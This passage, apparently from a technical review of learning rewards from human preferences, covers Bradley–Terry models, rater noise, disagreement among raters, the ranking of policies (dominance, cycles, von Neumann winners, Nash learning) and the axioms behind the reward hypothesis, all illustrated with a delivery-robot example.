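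The premise that other options make no difference also matters when raters see several options at once. The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a rule due to Luce and Shepard, in which the chance of choosing an option is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the options. Suppose raters split evenly between F and S, and the designer adds an exact copy of F. Under the rule, the share choosing S drops from a half to a third. But raters torn between speed and safety would more plausibly keep choosing S about half the time. Adding F-minus might push raters towards F because F looks better beside it, which consumer researchers call the decoy effect. Showing two clips at a time avoids most of the problem, although an earlier pair may still influence how a rater judges the next.

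### Four reasons for an even split

A 50/50 split can arise in at least four ways. In principle a designer could tell them apart by asking more questions:

| Reason for the split | Ask the same rater again | Improve one run slightly | Give the rater more time and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runs are equally good | Answers vary | The improved run wins | Answers still vary |
| The rater cannot rank them | Answers vary, or the rater declines | The split remains | The split remains |
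| The judgement is hard | Answers vary | The split may remain | One run wins |
| Two groups of raters disagree | Each rater repeats the same answer | The split remains | The split remains |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.5 only when utilities are equal, so a model that fits the split assigns equal utility in all four cases.

In the delivery example, the clear preference for F over F-minus again rules out indifference but leaves the other three explanations possible. Half the raters may care mostly about speed and put S last, while the other half care mostly about safety and put S first. Or every rater may be unable to rank S against either run and click arbitrarily. Or S may belong between F and F-minus, too close to both to judge quickly, whereas F and F-minus are easy to compare because they differ only in time. All three explanations produce the same percentages but need different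 remedies. Better information helps with a hard judgement, and a disagreement requires a decision about whose preferences count, but neither remedy helps a rater who cannot rank the runs.

In practice, the data may not show the split. Sun and colleagues note that a typical language-model dataset compares each response with another only once, so the program has one label for each pair and has to infer the rest from similar pairs.

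### How raters err

The formula also implies that two pairs with the same difference in utility are equally easy to judge. This is doubtful, because a pair that differs in speed, distance and smoothness takes more thought to judge than one that differs only in speed. Some mistakes also don't depend on utility. Suppose A is far better than B and B is far better than C, but the rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1 for each pair, including A over C. But the formula multiplies the odds for A over B and B over C, which gives 81 to 1 for A over C, or 98.8%, while the rater actually picks A 90% of the time. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also distinguishes Bradley–Terry errors, which fall mainly on close pairs, from random flips, which corrupt easy pairs too and produce labels that no reward function can explain.

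Researchers often study such errors with simulated raters, following the B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues. B-Pref has six kinds of rater, all of which judge a clip by its total reward.

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | Picks by the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistaken | Answers as the oracle does, then flips 10% of the answers |
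| Skipping | Skips the pair if both totals are below a threshold |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Short-sighted | Counts a step t steps before the end of the clip at 0.9^t of its reward |

Lee and colleagues tested two methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs each. One was an updated version of the procedure of Christiano and colleagues. The other, PEBBLE, has the agent explore before the first comparison so that the early clips are more varied, and it rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Results were poor with both error-prone raters, the stochastic one and the mistaken one. On the four-legged walking task, the skipping and tie-calling raters produced better agents than the oracle.

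The agents did poorly even though the stochastic rater follows exactly the Bradley–Terry formula used in the reward model. Noisy labels can therefore hurt an agent when labels are limited, even if the choice model is correct, so these results are not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. B-Pref mainly measures how much noise the methods can tolerate.

The skipping rater cannot represent a conflict between speed and safety, as the three delivery runs show. The rater skips F against S only if both totals are below the threshold, and skips S against F-minus only if the total for F-minus is below it too. A rater that skips both comparisons must therefore also skip F against F-minus, the easiest of the three. This holds for any reward function and any threshold.

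Later researchers have kept these raters. *RIME* (2024) uses the same skipping rule, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's errors to users who label behaviour as good or bad instead of comparing it. To handle wrong labels, RIME keeps answers that are close to the reward model's predictions and flips some of those that are far from them. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RIME and similar methods do well when a program flips every label with the same probability, but people probably make more mistakes on some kinds of clip than on others. Flipping unexpected answers is also risky when raters disagree. If most raters want a fast robot and a minority consistently want a cautious one, the method may flip the minority's answers even though they are not mistakes.

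### Labels from people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. This usually includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received and the day of the week.

Their main theorem shows that a Bradley–Terry model in this situation learns scores that rank outcomes by their Borda count, if raters compare every pair equally often and the program has unlimited data. An outcome's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison, and it corresponds to a long-established voting rule. In the delivery example, F wins 72.5% of its comparisons, S wins 50% and F-minus wins 27.5%, so the learned order is F, S, F-minus. The theorem holds because the best fit matches each outcome's predicted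 wins to its actual wins, which is the condition that gave us 0.66, and an outcome with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading it, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing the information does more good than harm, with an average effect of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But showing it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

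Variation in the value of a single option can have the same effect. In one simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option is a number a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth a. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average but wins only half of its comparisons, while the option 0.5 wins 60%. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks 0.5 above 0.9, even though 0.5 is worth less on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

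Whether this is a defect depends on the case. They point out that giving less weight to extreme utilities hurts the low-income students, but catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. A rater who wants S to come first can help it by claiming that F-minus is better than F.

They tested the effect on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the chatbot responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model agreed with raters about helpfulness only 49.5% of the time, which is no better than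 guessing. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs and agreed with raters about helpfulness 68.2% of the time.

Their proposed remedy is a model that predicts a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the answers. In one version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combination, so the model detected the mixture without being given that information. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate (the bottom 1% of the distribution) cut the jailbreak rate to between 13.4% and 20.3%, depending on the version, with helpfulness accuracy of about 66%. The improvement came from the pessimism, since ranking responses by the same models' average utilities gave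 higher jailbreak rates than the standard model. Pessimism suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it might not settle a disagreement about speed and safety in favour of the right people.

Disagreement is also common when everyone receives the same instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two sets of paired chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of 12,000. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

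Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the cases in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each sample, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. They conclude that most disagreements reflect taste rather than carelessness. This is plausible, although they inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with one another about them (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6).

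A reward model should at least give disputed pairs similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a strongly disputed pair had a smaller gap in scores than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on the majority's choices achieved 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual answer did not help. Even when most raters had called a MultiPref pair a tie, the majority-trained model gave one of the responses an average probability of 0.66 of being preferred. In theory an even split produces equal scores, but real reward models can predict clear winners that the raters did not choose. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response raised the results to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable.

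### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when all five premises hold, comparisons do not determine the reward completely. As with the constant error in step rewards, adding the same number to every score changes no predicted answer. The ambiguity is greater for language models, because raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant for each prompt then changes no prediction either. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore does not mean that the poem is better. Comparing responses to different prompts would remove this extra ambiguity. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons because the differences in quality tend to be larger and so easier for raters to see.

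Drago and colleagues treat an added constant as the only ambiguity in the single-score case, while Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *UBP2* that comparisons do not reveal the scale of the reward either. They differ because they make different assumptions about rater errors. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1. A more careful rater with the same values might pick A 88% of the time, giving a gap of 2. The learned gap therefore depends on both how strongly the rater prefers A and how careful the rater is, and the two can be separated only by making an assumption about carefulness.

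If the rater never errs, the answers cannot determine the scale of the scores. Any scores in the right order agree with the answers, and moving them further apart always improves the fit, so no set of scores fits best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty for large scores to keep them finite. Very uneven pairs cause a milder form of the problem, because the comparisons that raters find easiest reveal the least about the size of a difference. A gap of 5 predicts 99.3% agreement and a gap of 6 predicts 99.8%, so a program would need a great many answers to tell them apart.

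Comparing complete runs also leaves it ambiguous how reward is distributed within each run. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 3 points when the robot enters the high street and subtracts 3 when it leaves. With no discounting, a complete run that starts and ends elsewhere has the same total as before, so comparisons of complete runs cannot reveal the error. Comparisons of clips can, because a clip may end while the robot is still in the high street. The error does no harm if the agent always completes its runs, since the best complete run stays the same. Skalse and colleagues (2023) analysed ambiguities of this kind for several sources of data, including trajectory comparisons.

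### The case for one score

Despite these problems, single-score models often work well. Christiano and colleagues used one to train capable simulated robots. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, has used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 130 of them from 1.7 million comparisons, a task close to the formula's original use in ranking competitors. Zhang and colleagues found that the model with means and variances predicted individual raters' choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context disturbs the utility of every outcome independently and in the same way, the learned order still generally matches the order by average utility.

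Sun and colleagues offer a more general defence, arguing that a reward model only needs to score A higher than B whenever A is better, a property they call order consistency. It does not need to predict how often raters will choose A over B. If a program generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order lead to the same choice. Requiring only the right order makes most of the Bradley–Terry premises unnecessary. They still assume that each response has a true utility, but raters' errors need not follow a logistic curve. Raters only need to do no worse than chance and become more accurate as the difference in utility grows.

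To show that the formula is optional, they tried a simpler method: they labelled each response as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that response alone, and used the classifier's output as the score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 training runs with six language models. For each test prompt, they generated 500 responses and kept the one with the highest learned score. The classifiers generally chose better responses and were less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

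This is good evidence that the exact formula matters less than its popularity suggests. It is weaker evidence for a single score, because the labels did not come from people. Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as raters and added errors that depended on the difference in score, so every pair had a correct answer and there was no disagreement about what was good. The classifier would not solve the problem of hidden context either, because its score reflects how often a response is preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, which is again the Borda count.

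Order consistency also assumes that the outcomes can be ranked. If raters cannot rank S against F or F-minus, S has no correct position, and a model that puts it in the middle has not preserved any order. Even a correct order is enough only when the program chooses among known outcomes. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to such settings, but a robot chooses how to drive before it knows what will happen. Suppose fast driving produces run F nine times in ten and a collision otherwise, while careful driving always produces S. If a collision scores 0, S scores 8 and F scores 10, fast driving averages 9 and beats careful driving. If S scores 9.5 instead, careful driving wins, although the order of the three outcomes is the same. The designer therefore needs the sizes of the differences between outcomes to choose how the robot should drive, and the Bradley–Terry model can supply them only if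 its premise about errors is correct.

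## From better trajectories to better policies

Raters compare runs, but the designer must choose a policy, and the same policy can produce run F one day and a collision the next. So the designer needs a rule for turning a ranking of runs into a ranking of policies. Wirth and Fürnkranz call this the key step in defining a preference-based problem, and the rules they list often rank policies differently.

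### Three kinds of dominance

Three of the rules use only comparisons between runs. In each, T₁ is a run of policy π₁ and T₂ is a run of policy π₂.

- **Dominance:** π₁ ranks above π₂ if every run it can produce is better than every run π₂ can produce.
- **Stochastic dominance:** π₁ ranks above π₂ if Pr(T₁ ⪰ T) ≥ Pr(T₂ ⪰ T) for every possible run T. Whatever standard the designer sets, π₁ is at least as likely to meet it.
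- **Probabilistic dominance:** π₁ ranks above π₂ if Pr(T₁ ≻ T₂) ≥ Pr(T₂ ≻ T₁). When each policy produces one run, π₁ wins at least as often as it loses.

Dominance works well when chance plays no part, since each policy then produces a single trajectory. Otherwise it is usually too strict to be useful. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that if every policy has a nonzero probability of taking every action, dominance never ranks one policy above another.

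Stochastic dominance can rank some policies whose outcomes overlap. If the rater can rank every run, a policy that stochastically dominates another has at least as high an average utility under any utility function that respects the ranking, so the designer doesn't need to know the utilities. But the rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked. In the earlier driving example, fast driving produces F nine times in ten and a collision otherwise, while careful driving always produces S. If the rater prefers F to S, neither policy dominates, because fast driving is more likely to produce something at least as good as F, and careful driving is more likely to produce something at least as good as S.

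Fürnkranz and colleagues extended stochastic dominance to partial orders, using a method that Massey published in 1987. They apply the same test to each run T and call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, so there may be many optimal policies. The test can give odd results. Suppose one policy produces an ideal run (4 minutes, 1.5 m) half the time and a terrible one (9 minutes, 0.3 m) otherwise, while another policy alternates at random between F and S. Each policy has a probability of 0.5 of doing at least as well as F, and 0.5 of doing at least as well as S. Only the first policy ever produces the ideal run, so it dominates, even though the second never produces the terrible one. Massey's method also allows a stricter test that considers groups of runs. The second policy always produces a run that is at least as good as F or at least as good as S, and the first does so only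 half the time, so under the stricter test neither dominates. (A later section covers the version of policy dominance that Drago and colleagues use.)

Probabilistic dominance can compare any two policies, and it is the easiest rule to check. The program generates a run from each policy, gets a preference between the two runs, and repeats. However, Wirth and Fürnkranz note that the rule can produce cycles, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

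### A cycle with no mistakes in it

Suppose a rater can rank nine outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies produces three of them with equal probability.

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Average rank | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Y, with probability 5/9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Z, with probability 5/9 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | X, with probability 5/9 |

The outcomes of X and Y can be paired in nine equally likely ways. X wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, and its 9 beats all three of Y's outcomes. Y likewise wins five of nine pairings against Z, and Z wins five of nine against X. Puzzle writers call such sets of numbers nontransitive dice. The player who picks second can always choose a die that is more likely to win.

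The rater in this example never errs and has a complete, transitive ranking of outcomes, so the cycle comes entirely from the randomness of the policies.

Cycles can also come from combining raters' rankings. If a third of raters rank three runs in the order a, b, c, another third in the order b, c, a, and the rest in the order c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. It is less clear whether individuals can have cyclic preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, cite experiments published by Amos Tversky in 1969 as showing that they can. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the matter as a long-standing research question.

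Xu, Wang and colleagues prove in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) that a cycle like that of X, Y and Z can arise in a Markov decision process even when raters always pick the run with the higher return. They also give a simpler example with two policies, one that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and one that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of comparisons.

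They conclude that assumptions about preferences between trajectories cannot lead to a unique solution, so they make an assumption about policies instead. Let V(π) be the expected return of a policy. They assume that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever V(π₁) > V(π₂),

Pr(T₁ ≻ T₂) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ [V(π₁) − V(π₂)]

and that this holds from every state. A policy with a higher average then always wins more than half of its comparisons, which rules out cycles between policies with different averages. The policy with the highest average beats all the others and is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century theorist of voting.

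Their conclusion is too broad as worded, because they go on to prove that one assumption about trajectories is sufficient. If the probability of preferring one trajectory to another, minus 1/2, is proportional to the difference in their returns, then averaging over trajectories gives the inequality above. But the Bradley–Terry formula is nonlinear in that difference, and applying it to trajectories does not guarantee the inequality. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and another always has a return of 2. The first has the higher average return, 3, but under the Bradley–Terry formula it is preferred in only about 38% of comparisons (0.3 × 0.9997 + 0.7 × 0.119).

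Under this assumption, Xu and colleagues give the first guarantees for general preference-based reinforcement learning with a limited amount of data. Given a simulator that can start from any state, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it compares the available actions, following the policy it has already chosen for later steps. Under a further condition on how preferences combine, the number of comparisons grows as H²SA/ε², where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss in expected return. For ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives four million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

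### Ranking policies by average utility

When ranking policies by how often they win and ranking them by average utility give different results, the designer can choose the average. Each run T gets a utility U(T), and each policy is scored by its expected utility, E[U(T)]. Because every policy then has a single score, the ranking cannot contain cycles.

As noted earlier, the designer then has to know how far apart the outcomes are, not only their order. If X, Y and Z have utilities equal to their ranks, all three policies tie at 5. If the best outcome is worth 12 instead of 9, X averages 6 and comes first. If the worst outcome is worth −60, Y averages about −15 and comes last. The ranking of outcomes is the same each time, and so are the answers of a rater who never errs. (The next section covers the axioms that would justify using expected utility at all.)

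Wang and colleagues consider the case where raters err in a known way. They assume that the probability of each answer depends on the difference in reward through a known formula, such as Bradley–Terry, whose slope never falls below some positive number α. They place a program between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a run, the program checks whether those functions give roughly the same difference in reward between that run and a fixed reference run. If they do, it returns that difference without consulting the raters. If they don't, it has raters compare the two runs many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

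The algorithm needs no more practice in the environment than it would with a real reward, and the number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long training lasts. In this sense, learning from preferences is hardly more difficult than learning from rewards. But Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the formula is unknown, or if it is flat, as it is for a rater who never errs. Even when the condition on the slope holds, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/α². If a run has ten steps worth up to 1 each, two returns can differ by 10, where the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is only about 0.000045 and 1/α² is nearly half a billion. This is a worst-case bound, and practical methods may need far fewer comparisons.

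### Ranking policies by their wins

A designer who doesn't trust the numbers can rank policies by how often their runs win. Wirth and Fürnkranz describe one approach that scores a policy by the probability that its runs beat other runs from the same state. Every policy gets a number, so the ranking has no cycles, but it depends on which runs the policies are compared with. Policy Z scores highest against runs from policy X, but X scores highest against runs from policy Y.

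Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in another paper with the main title *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow their rules from the theory of elections. One policy beats another if it wins more comparisons than it loses. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside it. If one policy beats all the others, the set contains only that policy. In the example, it contains X, Y and Z. To rank policies within a cycle, Busa-Fekete and colleagues count how many others each beats, which election theorists call the Copeland score. They show that members of the Smith set always score higher than non-members.

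Their program generates a group of policies, samples runs from each until it can identify with high confidence which have the highest Copeland scores, and creates new policies from those. It needs no utilities, but the ranking again depends on which policies are in the group. X, Y and Z each beat one policy, so they tie. If the program also generates an exact copy of X, then Z beats both X and the copy and comes first, even though the copy adds no information about Z.

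The method counts a pair of incomparable runs as half a win for each side. This makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it turns every incomparable pair into a tie. The program's guarantee also requires that no two policies win exactly half of their comparisons against each other, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues expect to be almost always true in practice. But if one policy always produces F, another always produces S, and the rater cannot rank F against S, then each policy wins exactly half and further sampling can never separate them.

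### The von Neumann winner

Another way out of the cycle is to let the agent choose a policy at random before each run. A von Neumann winner is a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, counting a tie as half a win. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that one exists when there are finitely many policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that one also exists for continuous families of policies, under some technical conditions.

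In the example, suppose the agent uses X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. Its chance of beating X is x/2 + 4y/9 + 5z/9, which exceeds 1/2 by (z − y)/18, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with X only if z ≥ y. The corresponding condition for Y is x ≥ z, and for Z it is y ≥ x. All three conditions hold only if x = y = z = 1/3. The von Neumann winner therefore uses each policy a third of the time, and it wins exactly half of its comparisons with each of them.

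*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts the win probabilities in a matrix P, which helps with larger problems. If two players choose among the options with probabilities p and q, the first wins with probability pᵀPq. When both try to win, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Since the players have the same options, both can use the same strategy at equilibrium, and that strategy is the von Neumann winner.

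Social choice theorists call the same idea maximal lotteries. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only solution with two attractive properties. First, if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Second, adding a near-duplicate of one option doesn't change the chances of the others. If the designer adds a copy of X, the two copies share X's one-third chance, while Y and Z keep theirs.

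The von Neumann winner does not depend on how much better one outcome is than another. When raters have a hidden utility, it is the policy with the highest utility if chance plays no part, but it may not be otherwise. For example, if raters prefer F to S, fast driving wins 90% of comparisons with careful driving. If these are the only two options, the von Neumann winner always drives fast, however terrible the collision.

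A von Neumann winner is also hard to compute. Xu and colleagues set it aside because finding one usually means handling an exponential number of policies. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Wang and colleagues avoid listing them by creating two copies of the environment, each with its own player. Neither player can affect or observe the other's copy. At the end, a rater compares the two runs, and the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. An equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner for the original problem.

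If the rater's answer depends only on the final states, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent controls. The number of comparisons then grows as S²AH³/ε², or four billion for the small problem above. Xu and colleagues' figure was four million, which suggests that dropping the hidden reward requires much more data, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because ε now measures a gap in win probability and there is no simulator. The final state can still reflect earlier events if it includes a running record of the delivery time and the closest pass, although this increases S. For preferences that depend on the whole run in an arbitrary way, Wang and colleagues bound the amount of data needed but do not claim that the computation is fast.

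### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues brought this approach to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't give each response its own score. In the ideal case, its predictions also don't depend on which responses the designer happened to compare, unlike the scores from a Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, the score of F relative to S depended on whether F-minus or S-minus was in the data.

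The goal is a von Neumann winner with one modification. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the language model before this training:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to those on which the preference model is reliable, and it ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium.

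Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps. It creates an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy. It then uses the preference model to estimate how often each response would beat the opponent's. Finally, it takes a small step from the blended policy to make the successful responses more likely. Simple self-play can fail to converge when preferences are cyclic, and many older algorithms converge only if all their past policies are averaged, which is impractical when each is a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest Nash-MD policy converges to the equilibrium without averaging. After T steps, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

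Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained on a conventional reward. Pure self-play won 48.9%, and training only against the reference model won 14.8%. They warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. The experiment also doesn't show that cycles matter in practice. The judge preferred the reward-trained model to the self-play model (51.1%), the self-play model to an average of past policies from another variant (51.2%), and that average to the reward-trained model (51.0%). These preferences form a cycle, but margins this small could easily be noise.

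Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium better reflects a divided population. In their example, one group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and a third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the equilibrium without a penalty gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A Bradley–Terry model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so an agent that maximizes the score always gives answer 1. If the first group grows to just over a third, that agent always gives answer 2 instead, while the equilibrium barely changes. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show whether people want a chatbot to answer at random.

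Later work has mostly extended the method. Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, apply it to whole conversations and prove that it converges when it is given the transition probabilities and the preference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images and similar data. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) adds more players and reports better results than earlier methods on instruction-following and reasoning benchmarks. The paper presents this as evidence that more players better capture the variety of human preferences, but the higher scores could have other causes.

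There is less theory on how such agents learn while still collecting comparisons, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes existing results as scarce. Some learning bounds grow exponentially with the regularization parameter. An earlier method avoided this growth, but it had to estimate a preference model and assumed access to a routine that solves the game. The 2026 paper's method also avoids it, without either requirement.

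### Why mixing does not settle incomparability

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to be mixed when no single response wins a majority against every other. In a cycle, the raters' answers give a reason to mix, because an agent that always uses X loses to Z more often than not, and agents that always use Y or always use Z each lose to another response in the same way.

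For the three delivery runs, raters split evenly on F against S and on S against F-minus, and 95% prefer F to F-minus. If the agent produces F-minus with any positive probability, it wins less than half of its comparisons with F. If it never produces F-minus, it wins at least half of its comparisons with all three runs. So always producing F, always producing S, and every mixture of the two are von Neumann winners. This improves on the Bradley–Terry fit, which placed F above S because of an irrelevant third run. But the solution doesn't determine how often the agent should drive fast, and it would be the same if raters thought F and S were equally good.

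The preference model already loses the distinction between a tie and "cannot compare". Munos and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring F to S and the probability of preferring S to F add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "cannot compare". Counting that answer as half a win for each side satisfies the assumption but records the answer as a tie.

The penalty in Nash learning selects a single mixture, but it takes the proportions from the reference policy μ. If F and S are the only options and raters split evenly, neither player gains by moving away from μ, so the equilibrium is μ. A robot that drove fast on 80% of its runs before training will still do so afterwards, although no rater said that speed matters more than a pedestrian's space.

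## When a reward function can express a set of preferences

Scoring policies by average utility avoids cycles, but it makes sense only if the rater's preferences fit such a score. Reinforcement learning usually makes a stronger assumption, Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the five axioms that preferences must satisfy for this to be true. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern and give each run a utility. The fifth lets a designer divide that utility into rewards for single steps.

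### Four axioms for a utility

The axioms are about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible runs with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of run F and a 10% chance of a collision. Every policy produces a lottery over runs, so a ranking of lotteries also ranks policies.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the rater prefers one or finds them equally good | Every lottery has a place in the ranking |
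| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The ranking has no cycles |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | A lottery's utility is the average utility of its runs |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | One number per run is enough |

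Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Only the utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Continuity also lets us measure utilities. If a collision has a utility of 0 and F has a utility of 10, we can find the utility of S by offering the rater a choice between S and a gamble that produces either F or a collision. S has a utility of 8 if the rater is indifferent when the chance of F is 80%, and 9.5 if the rater is indifferent only when it is 95%. In the earlier driving example, these two values led to opposite choices between fast and careful driving. A rater who only compares finished runs never compares an outcome with a gamble.

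Independence was controversial from the start, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that people's choices depart from expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals may be rational even if the way they pursue them is not. This reply is weaker in preference-based learning, where the rater's choices are the only evidence about the goal.

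Independence also conflicts with a common training technique that gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions at random. If two actions are equally good, independence implies that choosing between them by coin toss is as good as either, but the bonus makes the coin toss better. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying independence only to randomness outside the policy, so that the agent's own random choices can earn a bonus.

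Continuity fails for a rater who would not accept even the slightest extra risk of a collision to save any amount of time. If this rater prefers F to S, getting F for certain is better than S, but a gamble with any chance of a collision is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as S. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this preference "Safety First". They show that representing it requires two numbers, with the agent comparing safety first and using the second number only to break ties. Their work extends Hausner's 1954 theorem that the other three axioms still produce expected utilities without continuity, but that each utility may be a list of numbers compared in this way. The ranking is still complete, so such a list cannot represent the preferences of a rater who cannot rank S against F.

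### From whole runs to single steps

The first four axioms give every run a utility, including an unfinished one. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the designer can simply reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the run:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with that step added. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole run minus a constant. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for history-dependent rewards without a fifth axiom.

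Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means that step t comes first and A follows, and γ(t) is the discount factor, which may now differ from step to step. An identical first step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor and can never reverse one.

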